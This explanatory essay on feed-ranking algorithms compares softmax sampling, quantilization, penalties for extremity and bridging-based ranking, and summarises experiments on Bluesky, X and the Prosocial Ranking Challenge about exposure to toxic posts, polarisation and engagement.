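A feed has to order many posts, so it needs a version of softmax sampling for whole rankings. *Neural Methods for Effective, Efficient, and Exposure-Aware Information Retrieval* (2020) describes Plackett–Luce sampling, which draws the first item with softmax probabilities, removes it, and repeats the draw on the remaining items until all are ranked. When the five replies about closing the city centre to cars are scored by predicted answers and sampled this way at temperature 1, the insult D comes first 46% of the time. When it does, the radical proposal E comes second 52% of the time. D and E fill the top two places, in either order, in 42% of rankings,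 compared with 100% if the system sorts by score and 10% if it shuffles.

Researchers developed randomised rankings for other purposes. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, trace them to click exploration, which means showing items that have little click data to find out whether people click on them. Their own goal is fairness, so they propose that equally relevant items should get equal attention on average. Suppose every user sees the first post, and each later post gets half as much attention as the one above it. In a fixed order, two equally good posts get attention of 1 and 0.5. If the system orders them at random each time, both average 0.75. The same reasoning applies when an insult scores barely higher than a civil post, since sorting by score would give the insult twice the attention.

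Diaz and colleagues found that more randomness spreads attention more evenly but also moves it to less relevant items. They didn't measure extremity.

A feed can also reserve a few places for random posts and sort the rest. Random posts have the pool's average extremity, so if they fill a tenth of the places, the feed's shift in extremity falls by about a tenth. X's code allows one random place in 35, though it is off by default, and this would remove at most about 3% of the shift. Random posts might help more by improving the score, because a predictor trained on more reactions to unusual posts should make smaller errors about them. But randomness can also backfire. In a simulated recommender by Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, a little randomness led the system to find more habit-forming items.

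### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization, which means drawing at random from the top-scoring fraction of candidates. If a score leaves out something people care about, the very highest-scoring actions may do a lot of damage to it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program built only to make money on the stock market, which might cause a crash in the process.

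A 10% quantilizer for a chatbot would sample from the best-scoring tenth of the replies the model might write, keeping their relative probabilities. Each of these replies becomes ten times as likely as before, and the others are never chosen. With a fraction $q$, no reply can become more than $1/q$ times as likely. If 1% of the model's drafts are insults, a 10% quantilizer can't raise that share above 10%.

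Best-of-10 has nearly the same limit, 9.6%, but a lower average score. With normally distributed scores, it averages 1.54 standard deviations above the pool's average, compared with 1.75 for the quantilizer, because 35% of the time none of its ten drafts is in the top tenth. If the developers know which score marks the top tenth, the chatbot can write drafts one at a time and send the first that reaches it. That takes ten drafts on average, the same number as best-of-10, but the cut-off varies between conversations and takes extra work to estimate.

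*Explained Simply*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that quantilizers choose from many mild actions and very few extreme ones, so they are very unlikely to pick an extreme one. That holds only if extreme actions are rare among the top scorers. If 20% of a chatbot's drafts are insults and the score favours them, a 10% quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring 10% of drafts, could reply with an insult every time.

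### The cost in average score

The next table applies these rules to a pool of 1,000 posts with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.2 between score and extremity. Both columns are in standard deviations from the pool's average.

| Rule | Average score | Shift in extremity |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax selection | 3.24 | 0.65 |
| Random post from the top 1% | 2.65 | 0.53 |
| Argmax from a random 100 of the posts | 2.51 | 0.50 |
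| Random post from the top 10% | 1.75 | 0.35 |
| Softmax sampling, b = 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Uniform draw | 0 | 0 |
| Argmax on a score with a penalty | 3.18 | 0 |

In every row but the last, the shift in extremity is one-fifth of the average score. The rules in those rows use only the score, so the correlation formula applies to all of them, and none can lower extremity without lowering the average score in the same proportion. Choosing from the top 10% instead of taking the maximum lowers both by 46%.

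The last row keeps argmax selection but subtracts a penalty for extremity:

$$s_i' = s_i - r e_i$$

This adjusted score has no correlation with extremity, so the winner is on average no more extreme than the pool. Its correlation with the original score is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or 0.98, where $r$ is the correlation between the original score and extremity. The winner therefore keeps 98% of the gain in original score that selecting on the original score would give. Even if $r$ were 0.5, removing the whole shift toward extremity would reduce that gain by only 13%.

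Weakening the selection works better when provocative posts are concentrated at the very top. In the earlier example of unequal spread, provocative posts make up 5% of the pool but are selected 55% of the time when the highest-scoring of 1,000 posts is chosen. Drawing at random from the top 10% cuts their share to just under 10%, but it also halves the average score, from 3.6 to 1.8. A filter that removed every provocative post before ranking would cut their share to zero and lower the average score only to 3.2. If the filter missed one provocative post in ten, they would be selected about 9% of the time, about the same as with the random draw, but the average score would be much higher.

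These comparisons assume that the company can measure extremity. The main advantage of randomisation is that it doesn't require this. A company that doesn't know which kind of harmful content its score favours can still limit the damage by selecting less strongly.

### Experiments with random feeds

An ideal test would rank a set of posts by score, show some people the top posts and others a random selection, and measure how extreme the two selections are. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment that comes close. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted up, voted down or ignored 72 short posts on six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on each topic, read a feed of three posts, and stated their beliefs again.

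Some of these people got random posts, some got the posts with the most engagement of any kind, and some got a personalised feed of posts that their own political side had approved of. The personalised feed led to more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other feed in the experiment, including the random draw from the same posts, although readers rated its posts as more insightful. This effect on beliefs doesn't show that the selected posts were more extreme, because moderate posts from only one side can also polarise people. The selection was also much weaker than in a real feed, since there were only about 12 posts per topic.

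*Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks* (Proma, Baten and colleagues, 2024) randomised people's contacts instead of posts. In each of five rounds, 163 participants rated a statement about spending money on climate change, read three other participants' answers, and could then change their rating. One group mostly read answers from people with similar views, while the other mostly read answers from random people.

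The random group changed their ratings 27.4% of the time and the similar group 22.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The people the random group chose to follow had ratings an average of 1.55 points from their own on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.20 in the similar group. The people the random group declined to follow were 2.10 points away. Random recommendations therefore led participants to follow people whose ratings differed slightly more from their own, but participants partly offset this by tending to choose the closer people among those recommended.

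Neither experiment measured how extreme the displayed content was, so the case for randomisation as a remedy still depends mostly on the arithmetic.

### Penalties for toxic and hostile posts

There is better evidence for changing the score. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports on an experiment led by William Brady on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, 2,000 users got a chronological feed, a feed ranked by predicted engagement, or a "diversified extremity" feed. The diversified feed lowered the rank of toxic posts and posts from people who post very often, and favoured posts likely to lead to constructive dialogue.

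The engagement feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The diversified feed consistently showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. The researchers wrote all three algorithms, which rules out the hidden penalties that complicated the Facebook experiment. But the diversified feed changed several parts of the score together, so we can't tell which change mattered. Bluesky's users also lean left.

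Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a single change on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a later version of which appeared in *Science* in 2025. A browser extension intercepted each participant's ranked feed, and a language model checked every political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and distrust of other people. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up 10.6% of what participants saw at the start.

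After three days without changes, the intervention ran for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, which cut exposure by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. The table gives the differences from the control groups. Warmth and the two emotions are on 100-point scales.

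| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using X | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, while using X | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, while using X | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The 95% confidence intervals in the first row are wide (0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17). The effects on anger and sadness had faded by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

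Removing nearly all the hostile posts had an effect about as large as adding a quarter more. The similarity could be due to chance, but the added posts all supported the reader's own side, while the removed ones came from both sides. Posts that attack the other party may do more to change how readers feel about it.

Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts got more than non-political ones. If so, hostile posts would have scored higher on X mainly because they were political, and a penalty on hostility alone would reduce engagement only slightly.

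### Rewarding approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking ranks posts higher when people from opposing groups both like them. Suppose 60% of left-wing readers and 5% of right-wing readers approve of one post, and 30% of each group approve of another. A feed that ranks by the average of the two groups' approval rates puts the first post on top, with 32.5% against 30%. A feed that ranks by the lower of the two rates puts the second post on top, with 30% against 5%.

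The score has to distinguish approval from other reactions. A post saying "Only idiots drive into town" could get replies from both drivers and cyclists, so it would score well if the score measured only the variety of people engaging. CNetS, a research centre at Indiana University, developed a bridging algorithm that addresses this by scoring posts on both how politically diverse the people who engage are and whether their emotional response is positive or harmful.

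Bridging can still favour an insult that both groups enjoy because it is aimed at someone else. It also ranks polite but radical proposals lower if only one side supports them. Bridging therefore moves a feed towards agreement, which often overlaps with moderation but isn't the same thing. In the Copenhagen experiment, it brought liberals and conservatives closer together on some topics but not all.

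The largest test of such scores is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition for alternative feed algorithms. In a 2026 paper of the same name, Stray, Baker and colleagues report how five algorithms affected 9,386 Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. Two only reordered posts and comments. The first moved up those that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and the second also moved down insults and outrage. The other three changed the pool of posts as well. One replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to like, one recommended posts that contradicted party stereotypes, and one added news from 95 credible outlets.

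Together, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other fell by about 1.5 points out of 100. Only the algorithm that moved down insults and outrage (−0.042) and the one that added news (−0.044) had statistically significant effects individually. The algorithm that rewarded constructive posts without penalising outrage had no significant effect, but its effect was not clearly different from that of the algorithm that moved down insults and outrage. The algorithms had no significant effect on support for political violence or on empathy with the other side.

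Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 points as similar to the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found on X. The comparison is a little generous, because the 2.1 includes only warmer feelings towards opponents, while part of the 1.5 comes from people cooling towards their own party. But the extension's limits may also have made the effect smaller. It worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw their usual feeds on their phones, and it could reorder only the top 30 to 50 items that each platform had already selected. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because people would then have a reason to write more constructive posts. That is plausible, but an experiment on individuals can't test it.

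### Letting users choose the score

Users can also choose what a feed rewards. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the same 19 basic values as Epstein and colleagues. A language model labels the values that each post expresses, such as caring, achievement or novelty. The user gives each value a positive or negative weight, and the system sorts posts by a score that combines the labels and weights.

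In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants could distinguish a feed ranked by their values from X's own ranking of the same posts. This became harder as they adjusted more values. Across 188 feeds, the two rankings put an average of 53% of pairs of posts in the same order (a Kendall's tau of 0.06), while unrelated rankings would agree on 50%.

The value-based order was therefore almost unrelated to the engagement-based one. That removes most of the bias towards posts that get high engagement, but the feed could still be extreme if the chosen values tend to appear in extreme posts. For example, someone who gives a high weight to dominance might well get an angrier feed. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences had a similar weakness, because it mostly left out the reader's political opponents.

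Choosing a score also takes effort. In *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026), 15 Bluesky users described the feed they wanted in their own words, and a language model found and scored posts to match. The users filtered out toxic posts and discovered new material, but building the feed took more work than they were used to, and some found it a strain. Such tools may do little for people who never change the default feed.

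### Errors in the new score

Any new score has errors, and argmax selection favours posts that benefit from them. Suppose a classifier's ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with true extremity, and its errors are unrelated to engagement. In the pool of 1,000 posts, the platform would have to double the penalty to bring the winner's true extremity down to the pool's average. The winner's average engagement score would then be 2.99, only 8% lower than without a penalty.

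But the classifier would rate the winner 0.94 standard deviations below the pool's average extremity, because the ranking favors posts that the classifier rates as milder than they are. A company that checked its results with the same classifier would think its feed was much milder than the pool, when it was only average. Asking users how they feel, as the experiments on X and in the challenge did, avoids this mistake.

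People who post could make the problem worse by learning to write hostile posts that the classifier misses. Li and Gao's threshold rule, which requires a post to have enough predicted replies and quotes, would give them a reason to provoke replies. Classifier errors can also hurt particular people. For example, a penalty based on the Perspective API could hide harmless posts that mention minorities.

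Random selection prevents posts from exploiting a classifier's errors, but it shows people worse posts. With softmax sampling at b = 1, about 16% of the posts shown score below the pool's average. A quantilizer avoids this by choosing only from the top-scoring fraction. In a language model, a higher temperature also makes rare harmful answers more likely to appear over many samples, so it is a poor fix when the model's most probable answers are already safe.

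### The effect on engagement

Platforms might reject these remedies because they reduce engagement. El Malki and colleagues cite company experiments in which chronological feeds cut daily impressions on Twitter by about 38%, and time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Ranking by users' values might also reduce engagement substantially. If the value and engagement scores were both normally distributed, a Kendall's tau of 0.06 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.09, so the top posts by value would exceed average engagement by only about a tenth as much as the top posts by engagement do.

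Targeted changes to the score seem to reduce time spent on a platform much less. The five algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X, so X's own ranking evidently didn't maximise the time these people spent there. The results varied by algorithm, and the one designed to find posts both parties would like reduced time on X.

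Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement either, but their study was too small to rule out a substantial loss. Participants shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These drops of 16% and 38% would matter to a company if they are real.

Time spent is also a poor measure of whether people like the new feed. Across the three platforms in the challenge, users reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 standard deviations), mainly because of the algorithms that added news and challenged stereotypes. The algorithm that moved down insults and outrage had no significant effect on reported experiences.
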